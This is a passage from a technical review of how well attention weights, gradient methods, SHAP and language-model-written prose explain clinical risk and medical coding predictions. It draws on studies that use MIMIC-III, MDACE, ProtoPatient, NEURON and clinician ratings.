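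Rupp and colleagues recognised that attention in ExBEHRT can highlight a position but not the item within it that mattered, because the model adds together the embeddings of the diagnosis, procedure, laboratory test, age and other details at each position before the first attention layer. To identify the item, they used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. In a patient with blood cancer, this method gave the cancer code the largest attribution. However, they added up absolute values, so these attributions, like attention weights, don't show whether an item raised or lowered the predicted risk.

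Researchers still read attention maps this way. *Bi-Axial Transformers* (2025) shows the 20 highest weights for one patient whose death the model predicted correctly, and treats them as evidence of the relationships the model uses to make decisions. In *Arbitrary Data as Images* (2025), which also predicts death in hospital, the attention to one patient's text peaked in the chest X-ray section, even though that section contained no findings. The paper suggests that the section is generally important when it does contain information. The model may instead have been putting unneeded attention on an uninformative part of the text.

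### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give zero weight to everything, even when no token is relevant to it. Many heads put most of their weight on a token that carries little meaning, usually the first one. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

The first token is suited to this role in models that read from left to right, as most chatbots do. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can draw on the first, which can't draw on any other. In many models, the first token is a special marker that opens the text.

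*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured attention sinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the model with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. In a typical prompt, the largest model put almost 80% of all its attention on the first token, which marks the start of the text. A map of its raw weights would show that marker very dark and the clinical note nearly blank.

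The group also examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it a high weight. Otherwise, nearly all the weight goes to the opening marker, whose value is very small, so the head changes the embedding very little. A high weight on the marker therefore means the head is mostly inactive.

Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other attention weights makes the map readable but can mislead. Suppose an inactive head has a weight of 0.99 on the first token and 0.006 on "sepsis". After rescaling, "sepsis" has 60% of the remaining attention, although it contributed almost nothing to the head's output.

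Sinks can still be useful to the model. In the three-word example, "admitted" acts much like one. If it is deleted, softmax divides its weight between the other words, which raises the weight of "sepsis" to 0.73 and the log-odds from 0.27 to 0.60. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep information from mixing too much between tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's embeddings without the opening marker. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks in models of images and text also carry information about the whole input, so leaving them out of a map may hide something the model uses.

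A hospital can't draw an attention map for a closed chatbot, because it receives the text of an answer without the attention weights. An open model's attention weights are available, but a large model produces a great many of them. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 attention heads, and each one computes a new set of weights for every token of the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning before giving a risk of 30%, the token "30" may draw mainly on that reasoning and only indirectly on the patient's note.

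### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and whether very different weights would change the prediction. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. A single attention step before the output then takes a weighted average of these summaries. This is simpler than a transformer's many layers of attention, so it should be easier to interpret.

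The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. In the three-word example, changing the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0, 0.51 and 0.49 gives the same log-odds, but on the new map "admitted" is blank and "walking" is almost as dark as "sepsis". Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention weights should not be treated as explanations.

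Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training, separately for each text, so there was no evidence that any trained network would produce them. Alternative weights are also easy to find when an average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

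"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four new tests, run on datasets that included two from MIMIC-III. The MIMIC-III tasks were to identify patients with diabetes from discharge summaries and to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia. Both tasks concern existing diagnoses, not future risk.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained the networks with equal attention weights for all words. The F1 score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights were useful there. On one set of news articles the score barely changed (0.964 to 0.960), and they argued that such a dataset can't settle whether attention explains a prediction, because the task doesn't need attention.

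Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied considerably between runs. This makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights less surprising, but it also means that a clinician's attention map could change whenever the developer retrains the model.

In the third test, a simpler network processed each word without its context and combined the results using fixed weights. Its F1 score for diabetes was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights taken from the recurrent network. The recurrent network's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task.

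Finally, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. For diabetes, one such network's probabilities differed from the original's by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Its weights differed from the original weights by 0.41, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for no overlap. When they made the weights differ more from the originals and used them in the simpler network, the F1 score was only 0.503. But in the anaemia task, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

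Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Their results are evidence against the claim that attention is arbitrary. The results also confirm that two trained networks can give a patient nearly the same risk with quite different attention maps, which is a serious problem for a doctor who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction.

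### The test on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the original experiments on hospital records. Three of the five tasks used MIMIC-III: predicting readmission within 30 days, predicting death within a year, and identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

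The table gives results for the recurrent network. The correlations are averages, shown as a range where they differed between patients with and without the outcome.

| Task | AUC without attention | AUC with attention | AUC of logistic regression on word counts | Correlation of attention with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.33–0.35 |
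| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.24–0.33 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Attention raised the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, but only to about the level of logistic regression on word counts. A doctor could read the importance of each word directly from the regression's coefficients.

The correlation measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order of importance, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations were statistically significant in every case, but even a weak correlation is likely to be significant in notes that average thousands of words.

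Agreement with gradients was much better in a simpler network that processed each word separately, with correlations of about 0.65 for readmission and 0.76 for death. In the recurrent network, the summary at "sepsis" also contains information from the words around it, so a weight at that position doesn't reflect "sepsis" alone. Transformers mix words repeatedly, which is a reason to expect the same problem in them. Gradients are an imperfect standard, as the group acknowledges, so low agreement doesn't prove that the attention weights are wrong.

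The group then altered the attention weights in two ways. They shuffled each note's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, and they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In most cases the predictions stayed nearly the same. For one intensive care patient, very different weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

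Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because these changes were made after training. In a third experiment, which partly addresses the objection, Jain and colleagues trained the network from the start with fixed attention weights based on each word's coefficient in the logistic regression. The AUC was 0.71 for readmission and 0.82 for death, almost the same as with learned attention, though the two sets of weights often differed considerably. The network evidently needs some way to emphasise informative words, but different sets of weights can do this.

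### Later evidence from transformers

Some researchers have tried to correct the weights instead of abandoning them. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes a correction that accounts for the size of the vectors the weights multiply. In the three-word example, multiplying each weight by the size of its word's effect would put "sepsis" first. Other methods combine attention with gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites an experiment by Serrano and Smith that removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone. AttInGrad, which the next section covers, is one of these methods.

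Transformer relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it backwards through the attention layers and the other parts of the network, keeping the total the same at each layer. Sarpong and Commey point out that attention weights alone lack this property. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who question why anyone should try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs directly. This is a fair question for a hospital, since anyone with enough access to record a model's attention can also delete a phrase and run the model again to see how the prediction changes.

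Recent tests on transformers also find that high attention need not mean high influence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how a language model responds to an instruction not to use a particular word. When the model was likely to use the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 if the model went on to use it and 0.012 if it did not. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where the model can draw information from but not whether it uses that information.

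*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of text into a struggling model's context to try to change its behaviour. The text that received the most attention had no effect, and the only text that changed the behaviour received less. The experiment was small, with 36 matched cases, and measured attention in one layer. Neither study involved clinical risk, but an attention map with the same weakness would highlight the wrong parts of a clinical note.

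Attention has done much better at a different task, finding the source of a sentence in a summary. In Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, the models summarised radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. The method works as follows:

1. For each token of the summary, average the attention weights over all layers and heads.
2. Add up the averages within each sentence of the source, and assign the token to the sentence with the highest total.
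3. Cite a source sentence if enough tokens in a summary sentence point to it.

With Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the citations had an F1 score of 0.92 for radiology reports and 0.88 for conversations. A medically trained model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, scored 0.97 and 0.94. Asking the models to cite their own sources gave scores between 0.29 and 0.42, not much better than random citations. The reference answers came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked only a sample of 100 by hand.

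When HuatuoGPT's citations were correct, the top source sentence typically received only about 2% of the attention, compared with 0.6% when they were wrong. Yan and colleagues used this difference to flag poorly supported sentences. Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's output with the lowest scores raised the share of supported statements from 61.7% to 72.6%. The scores were worse at separating supported from unsupported statements in Qwen3-8B (AUC 0.59, only slightly better than chance) than in HuatuoGPT (AUC 0.77).

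Yan and colleagues describe their attributions as correlational, not causal. This matters less for a summary than for a risk prediction, because a clinician can read the cited line in the note and see whether it supports the summary's sentence. A predicted risk of 30% doesn't appear in the note, so a clinician can't tell from reading the highlighted words whether they produced the prediction.

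## Highlighted words compared with evidence marked by clinicians

Researchers can compare SHAP, attention and gradient methods by running them on the same model and notes, then ranking the words by each method's scores. A deletion test checks faithfulness by removing the top-ranked words, which should change the prediction if those words drove it. An overlap test checks plausibility by comparing the top-ranked words with those that experts marked as evidence. Most of the clinical results come from medical coding, in which a model reads a hospital note and assigns standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Trained coders can point to the words that justify each code.

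### Two tests on one note

Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a note should get the code for pneumonia. A human coder marks "consolidation" and "cough" as the evidence. Explanation A highlights "consolidation" and "azithromycin", an antibiotic, while explanation B highlights the same two words as the coder.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the highlighted words | 16% | 56% |
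| Probability with only the highlighted words | 72% | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Overlap with the coder's words (F1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Comprehensiveness is the proportional fall in the prediction when the highlighted words are removed. For A, it is (80 − 16)/80, or 0.8. Sufficiency is the proportional fall when only the highlighted words are kept, so a lower score is better. For A, it is (80 − 72)/80, or 0.1. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of highlighted words that the coder marked and R is the share of marked words that the method highlighted. For A, P and R are both one half, so the F1 score is also one half.

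A describes this model better than B does, because the model relies heavily on the antibiotic, even though B looks perfect to the coder. A patient who takes azithromycin for something else might therefore get the wrong code. The overlap test can't detect this reliance because it doesn't run the model.

Deletion tests have the problems described earlier with repeated phrases and unrealistic notes. A model whose predictions change a lot when any text is removed will also tend to get high comprehensiveness scores, whichever method ranked the words.

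### Attention, gradients and AttInGrad

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, ran both tests on an encoder that assigns codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The marked evidence came from *MDACE* (2023), for which professional coders recoded 302 hospital stays and marked the words supporting each code. Edin's group set aside 61 of the summaries for testing. In the deletion tests, they removed or kept up to 100 top-ranked tokens and averaged the results across cut-offs.

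The table gives averages over ten training runs of the standard model. Input × gradient multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient, number by number, and takes the overall size of the result.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
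| Input × gradient | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Attention did better here than the dispute over it might suggest, and far better than attention rollout. This model's final attention layer has a separate set of weights for each code, and the output depends directly on that layer. Most of the attention maps in the previous section came from models without such a layer. Edin and colleagues warn that the results may differ for models whose last layer has several attention heads.

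Attention and gradients often disagreed about which tokens mattered, and their mistakes rarely coincided. The group therefore multiplied the two scores to create AttInGrad:

$$a_i=A_i\,\left\lVert x_i\odot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Aᵢ is the attention weight on token i for a given code, xᵢ is the token's embedding, and f is the model's output for that code. The part between the double bars is input × gradient. If a comma has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient score of 0.1, its AttInGrad score is 0.05. "Endocarditis", with 0.3 and 0.6, scores 0.18 and ranks above the comma despite its lower attention weight. The scores are never negative, so they can't show that a word made a code less likely.

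Attention often ranked punctuation and similar tokens highly, though these made up 32% of the test notes and only 6% of the marked evidence. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 0.37 to 0.40, still below AttInGrad's 0.42.

Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these tokens. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) supports this idea. It breaks a coding model's embeddings down into interpretable features and finds hidden meanings for more than 90% of the medically irrelevant tokens. A highlighted comma may therefore be a faithful explanation even though it looks absurd, and hiding it would make the display more plausible but not more faithful.

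The quality of attention maps also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation in F1 score of 0.053, compared with 0.012 for input × gradient. The group argues that training doesn't penalise the model for where it stores information, so the location can change each time.

### How SHAP did

Evidence on SHAP is limited. Kernel SHAP took about 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics processor, so Edin and colleagues tried it on only one trained model and did not report deletion tests. On that model, Kernel SHAP had an overlap F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.38 for attention and 0.40 for AttInGrad.

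However, F1 depends on the cut-off above which a token counts as highlighted. Kernel SHAP had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs, of any method, at 0.39 compared with 0.36 for AttInGrad. The study didn't include the SHAP library's faster grouped method, and its results don't show whether SHAP is more or less faithful than attention on clinical notes.

### Training a model to highlight the right words

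Developers can train a coding model to attend to the words that experts marked. In Edin and colleagues' tests, this raised attention's overlap F1 from 0.37 to 0.42. But the score for input × gradient barely changed (0.316 to 0.320), and it should have risen too if the model had learned to use better evidence. The group suggests that the training mainly corrected the attention weights and did not change the model's underlying logic.

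The sufficiency score for attention got worse, from 0.29 to 0.42. Part of the difference may come from how the two models respond to missing text, and Edin and colleagues themselves criticise earlier studies for using a closely related deletion score to compare models. Still, the result provides no evidence that more plausible highlights were more faithful.

In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained simple linear models to imitate an attention-based coding model and used the linear models' word weights as explanations. A classifier standing in for a clinician rated 65 of 99 of these explanations as informative, compared with 48 for the original model's attention. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the original's, though models can produce similar outputs by relying on different words.

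### How closely the highlights match human evidence

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined AttInGrad highlights from two of Edin's trained models. The better model had been trained with marked evidence, and its highlights included at least one marked token in roughly 80% of 586 cases. Exact matches were much less common.

In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had annotators with medical training mark evidence in 150 discharge summaries and compared it with the attention of three coding models. They found little overlap, with F1 scores for matching tokens between 0.03 and 0.05.

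Much of the gap comes from the scoring, so 0.04 exaggerates how poor the match was. Beckh and colleagues counted a single shared token as a hit, whereas Li and colleagues highlighted 200 tokens for every code, far more than the annotators usually marked. For PLM-ICD, the most plausible of the three models, a map that caught every marked token would still have scored only about 0.13, because most of the highlighted tokens would count as errors. PLM-ICD's F1 was 0.095 with 50 tokens per code on the 50 most common codes, which is still a poor match.

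The same 200 tokens did much better in a deletion test. When PLM-ICD received just these tokens, which made up 11–16% of the text, its coding precision fell by only 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for the full set. The tokens selected by attention evidently included much of what the model needed, even though the annotators would have chosen different words.

Human evidence is not a perfect standard either:

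- When a second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 of Li's documents, the F1 score between the two people was only 0.53.
- MDACE's coders often marked just one mention of a condition. A model that highlights "hypertension" in four places then gets three false positives.
- Some marked passages are hard to defend. For a history of nicotine dependence, one coder marked only "in the distant past".
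- Beckh and colleagues checked the highlights that shared no token with the marked evidence and judged that about half had the same meaning. The two people who did this had only basic medical knowledge.

Other mismatches may be real faults in the model. Beckh and colleagues found "acyclovir" highlighted alongside "shingles", and "anxiety" highlighted as evidence for depression. A drug can suggest a diagnosis, but doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition.

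Li and colleagues got a better match by asking a chatbot, Gemini 2 Flash, to find text supporting each code. Its F1 was 0.30, and giving it examples of human annotation improved its scores on the five codes they tested. The passages it found can help a person check whether a code is right, but they don't explain why the coding model assigned it, because Gemini was given the code and had no access to the coding model's calculations.

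Overlap scores also leave out codes that the model assigned by mistake, where a warning would be most useful. Experts mark evidence only for codes they consider correct, so there is nothing to compare with the highlights for a mistaken code. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many such codes there are.

### ProtoPatient

A study of diagnosis prediction did examine highlights for mistaken predictions. van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, built a model called ProtoPatient that reads only what doctors knew at admission and predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses a patient will have at discharge. It works as follows:

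1. For each diagnosis, the model computes attention weights over the note and uses them to average the token embeddings.
2. It measures the distance between this average and a prototype, a list of numbers learned during training that represents a typical case.
3. The closer the two are, the higher the predicted probability.
4. The display highlights the words with the most attention and shows the past patient closest to the prototype.

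The group masked the top 10% of tokens, then 20% and so on, and recorded how quickly the AUC fell. ProtoPatient's attention did better than LIME (a regression method similar to Kernel SHAP), leave-one-out and two gradient methods for all three diagnoses tested: sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia. The group did not test SHAP.

Attention's apparent advantage may come from the model, because the group ran the other four methods on a different one, PubMedBERT. ProtoPatient's AUC may have fallen faster because its attention found the important words, or because the model copes less well with missing text. Running all five methods on ProtoPatient would have separated these two possibilities.

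Two doctors then judged the highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 patient letters.

| Model's prediction | Highlights mostly relevant | Partially relevant | Hardly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the diagnosis | 78 | 3 | 7 |
| Predicted a diagnosis the patient didn't get | 50 | 12 | 9 |
| Missed the diagnosis | 22 | 10 | 12 |

The highlights were mostly relevant for 89% of the correct predictions, but also for 70% of the false alarms. Relevant highlights on a false alarm aren't necessarily a fault, because a patient can have real risk factors for sepsis and never develop it. But a doctor who sees sensible words highlighted learns little about whether the prediction is right.

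### From coding to future risk

A coder can mark "pneumonia" in a discharge summary because the patient has already had it, but no passage in the note records a readmission that hasn't happened yet. Doctors can mark what they consider risk factors, but they are then making their own forecast. If a model had correctly learned that missed appointments predict readmission, and the doctors marked only diagnoses, a faithful explanation would get a low overlap score. Overlap with doctors' marks therefore measures agreement with clinical opinion, and a hospital can't use the coding scores to judge how good its risk explanations are.

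Deletion tests carry over better because they need only the model, but the formulas need changing. Edin and colleagues count any rise in the prediction as zero. In the three-phrase note used to explain SHAP, deleting "walks independently" raises the predicted risk of death from 28% to 34%, so a phrase that matters would score zero. Dividing by the original prediction is also awkward when the model predicts a 10% risk even for an empty note. Deleting all three phrases gives a comprehensiveness of 0.64, less than the 0.79 from deleting only the two alarming ones. Reporting the change in percentage points, with its sign, avoids both problems.

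### Auditing combinations of findings

Clinicians can help without marking text in advance. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) measured how five open models responded to evidence, then asked medical reviewers whether the responses made sense. The models were Qwen2.5, OpenBioLLM, MedGemma, BioMistral and Med42, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They chose a diagnosis from a list rather than predicting a future event.

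For each of 500 structured cases from the DDXPlus dataset, the group selected eight findings, such as symptoms, past illnesses and explicit negatives. They ran the models on all 256 combinations of these findings. A further 400 cases, based on published case reports, had six findings each. The output was a margin, the log probability of one diagnosis minus that of its closest alternative.

They then calculated interactions among up to three findings. For findings a, b and c, the three-way interaction is

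$$I(a,b,c)=v(abc)-v(ab)-v(ac)-v(bc)+v(a)+v(b)+v(c)-v(\varnothing)$$

where v is the margin with only the listed findings visible. It is the part of their joint effect that the single findings and pairs don't account for.

Most of the interactions were medically reasonable. On DDXPlus, 87–90% of their total strength in each model came from findings that plausibly supported the diagnosis or favoured a competing one. Five reviewers examined 130 strong interactions and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid ones were among a group of 20 in which an absent finding increased support for a diagnosis. In some, "no recent travel" counted as evidence for asthma or Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The reviewers saw a deliberately selected sample, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur.

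Removing one finding at a time detected none of the 11 invalid interactions, and testing pairs detected four. The comparison is biased towards the three-way analysis, because the group had chosen the 11 from that analysis's results. Even so, it suggests that deleting words one at a time could miss faults that appear only in combination.

The number of suspicious interactions also depended on how the group hid a finding. When they replaced it with "not specified" instead of deleting it, the number per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 in BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 in Qwen. The deletion itself may therefore have caused most of the apparent faults in BioMistral.

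Finally, Liao and colleagues removed suspicious findings from otherwise complete cases. Skin symptoms had been part of strong interactions supporting an inguinal hernia, which makes little medical sense, but removing them increased the margin for hernia and didn't change its rank. The model didn't depend on the skin symptoms for its answer, although it had responded oddly to some partial cases. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, lowered the margin for that disease by 9.5 in Qwen, which still ranked it first. In BioMistral the margin fell by 6.1, and the model ranked another diagnosis first. Family history is relevant to this disease, so the highlight could have passed an overlap test, which wouldn't have shown how much the prediction depended on it.

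## Explanations written in sentences by a language model

A language model can explain a risk prediction in sentences, which many clinicians find easier to take in than a chart of SHAP values. A developer can compute SHAP values for a risk model and have a separate language model turn them into prose, or a chatbot that predicts the risk itself can write out its own reasons. The two kinds of explanation may look identical, but only the first can be checked against a list of SHAP values.

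### From SHAP values to a paragraph

A typical system for writing SHAP prose works like this:

1. Run the risk model on one patient and compute the SHAP values.
2. Rank the inputs by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, and keep the largest.
3. List each one with its name, the patient's measurement and whether it raised or lowered the risk.
4. Put the list into a prompt, often with the patient's notes or passages from clinical guidelines.
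5. Have the language model write the explanation.

Step 2 can leave out too much. Suppose a model's average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 15% for a woman with heart failure. Her high urea has a SHAP value of +8 percentage points, her low oxygen level +6 and her age +5, while seven reassuring measurements have −2 each. A paragraph based on the three largest values would give her doctor only reasons to worry. Added to the average, those three values alone would put her risk at 29%, almost twice the actual prediction.

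The language model can also misstate whether a factor raises or lowers risk, especially when the risk model has learned a counterintuitive relationship. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, studied people with acute heart failure whose systolic blood pressure averaged 115 among survivors and 108 among those who died. A risk model trained on these patients could learn that higher pressure lowers the risk. A language model may report the opposite, because many of the texts it was trained on describe high blood pressure as dangerous. It can also confuse units. A SHAP value of +0.7 in log-odds raises a 10% risk to about 18%, but a language model could describe it as a rise of 70 percentage points.

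The hardest errors to spot come from step 4. The paragraph might attribute the woman's low oxygen level to fluid in her lungs. That may well be the right diagnosis, but the SHAP value shows only that the oxygen measurement raised the prediction. Her doctor might conclude that the risk model had detected the fluid, when the language model had added that explanation from general medical knowledge.

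Without access to the risk model, a language model does much worse. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) asked GPT-4 ten times which inputs QRisk3 uses. QRisk3, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, has 21 inputs. GPT-4 left out at least one input every time and invented others, such as asthma, in nine answers. When the researchers gave it access to the paper describing the score, all ten answers were correct.

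Their system could also recalculate a risk score with one input changed, to show the effect of that change, which a paragraph about SHAP values can't do. It correctly answered all ten questions about such effects. Users could see which tool the language model had called and with what input.

### What NEURON's scores measure

NEURON predicts death in hospital for people in intensive care with acute heart failure. Its risk models are ordinary classifiers, the best of which had an AUC of 0.77. A language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, writes the explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's notes, a table of clinical thresholds and terms from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical concepts. To limit errors, ordinary code writes the lists of influential factors and measurements, and the language model combines everything into an overall interpretation.

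In the published example, the interpretation links high urea to cardiorenal syndrome (heart and kidney failure that worsen each other) and the low oxygen level to fluid in the lungs. It also recommends closer kidney monitoring and more breathing support. SHAP values can't support the diagnoses or the recommendations. The prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or the model's internal mechanics, so someone reading only the interpretation can't tell which statements describe the risk model.

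Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the prose covered 0.942 of the SHAP values. They define coverage as

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{mentioned}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|}$$

where φⱼ is the SHAP value of factor j and the sums run over the most influential factors. If the paragraph about the woman with heart failure mentioned her urea and oxygen but not her age, its coverage of the three largest values would be 14/19, or 0.74. It would score the same if it wrongly described her high urea as reassuring, because only the mention counts. The measure also leaves out the embedding of the patient's SNOMED CT codes, which the risk model uses but nobody can describe in words.

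The prose averaged only 0.718 on a stricter score, which requires a factor's name, value and direction all to be correct. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, because the group generated every paragraph from one fixed set of SHAP values but scored each against a freshly sampled set that was similar but not identical.

A second language model, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, rated 30 versions of the prose, all written from the same patient data, and 30 plain-text lists of SHAP values. It used four "human-aligned" criteria, but no human rated either set.

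| Criterion | SHAP values as text | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Nearly all of the prose's advantage over SHAP comes from its scores for usefulness and sensemaking (how well the text organises the facts into an interpretation). The two score almost the same on faithfulness. SHAP's faithfulness score is puzzlingly low, because the criterion was whether the text reflects the factors provided without inventing causes, and a plain list of those factors should score close to 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that variation between the sampled SHAP values may explain some of this, but the low score also raises doubts about the scorer.

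The written explanations also drew on notes and clinical knowledge that the SHAP lists lacked, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of sentences from the benefit of extra information. The 30 versions were all based on one patient's data, so they show how much the wording varies but not how well the system works across patients.

The group reports that a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the input showed that the patient was receiving neither. The larger model was more reliable, but the group still advises using the written explanations alongside SHAP and plans to have clinicians evaluate them.

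### Whether SHAP values improve the text

A language model can write a sensible paragraph about a very sick patient from the measurements alone. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what SHAP values add. For each of 120 intensive care admissions, GPT-4o wrote an interpretation of the patient's risk and recommended tests and treatment. It was given either the measurements alone, the measurements and a predicted risk of death from an XGBoost model, or the measurements, the predicted risk and its SHAP values. The researchers repeated this with three styles of prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, scored the texts from 0 to 100 on a 25-item scale.

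| Prompt | Measurements only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Including the SHAP values with the predicted risk improved results by 4.5 points with the detailed prompt, but by only 1.0 and 0.2 points with the others. Changing from the simple prompt to the conversation improved results by about 20 points. Yeh and colleagues call the benefit of SHAP modest, and suggest that it adds little when a measurement is so extreme that its meaning is obvious. It might help more with borderline values.

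They had checked the scoring against clinicians, which the NEURON study did not do. Six intensive care doctors, residents and nurses, working in panels of three, rated 90 texts, and Claude's scores agreed with theirs almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.979, where 1 is perfect). However, the 90 texts came from all three prompts, whose quality differed widely. Two raters who both notice large differences will agree closely overall, even if they disagree about differences of one point.

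The scale measures the quality of the text, not whether it describes the XGBoost model correctly. In one example, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini received the same SHAP values and named the same main risk factors. GPT-4o mini wrote brief summaries, while GPT-5 mini added possible causes, alternative diagnoses and disease mechanisms. These additions may be medically sound, but they contain no information about how XGBoost reached its prediction. In a larger comparison of eight language models, GPT-5 mini scored 96.0 and GPT-4o mini scored 83.5.

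### Twelve cardiologists and no comparison group

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, did ask clinicians. Their system detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG) rather than predicting a future condition. A tree-based classifier uses 40 features of each beat, and a language model turns the three to five largest SHAP values into a short report. One report attributes an "anomaly" prediction mainly to an unusually wide main spike (162 milliseconds) and an inverted T wave.

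Twelve cardiologists read the same set of reports and rated five statements. Eleven of them (91.7%) agreed that the report increases trust, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the trust result runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

A larger sample would narrow that interval, but the survey would still not test whether trust increased. Khalid and colleagues did not measure trust in the predictions without a report, so the 91.7% is the share who *believed* that the report had an effect. The cardiologists may have liked the system's predictions, which they could compare with the ECG. They might also have given the same ratings to a fluent paragraph based on textbook cardiology, without any SHAP values. They also had no alternative to the report, which made it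 easy to agree that it increases trust.

The two published examples both look like correct predictions, so they don't show how a cardiologist would react to a confident report on a wrong one. The reports also leave out a lot, since the three most influential features account for only about half of the combined SHAP values of the top ten, and the top five for 71%. These figures use average sizes across the test data, and the shares for a single beat may be higher.

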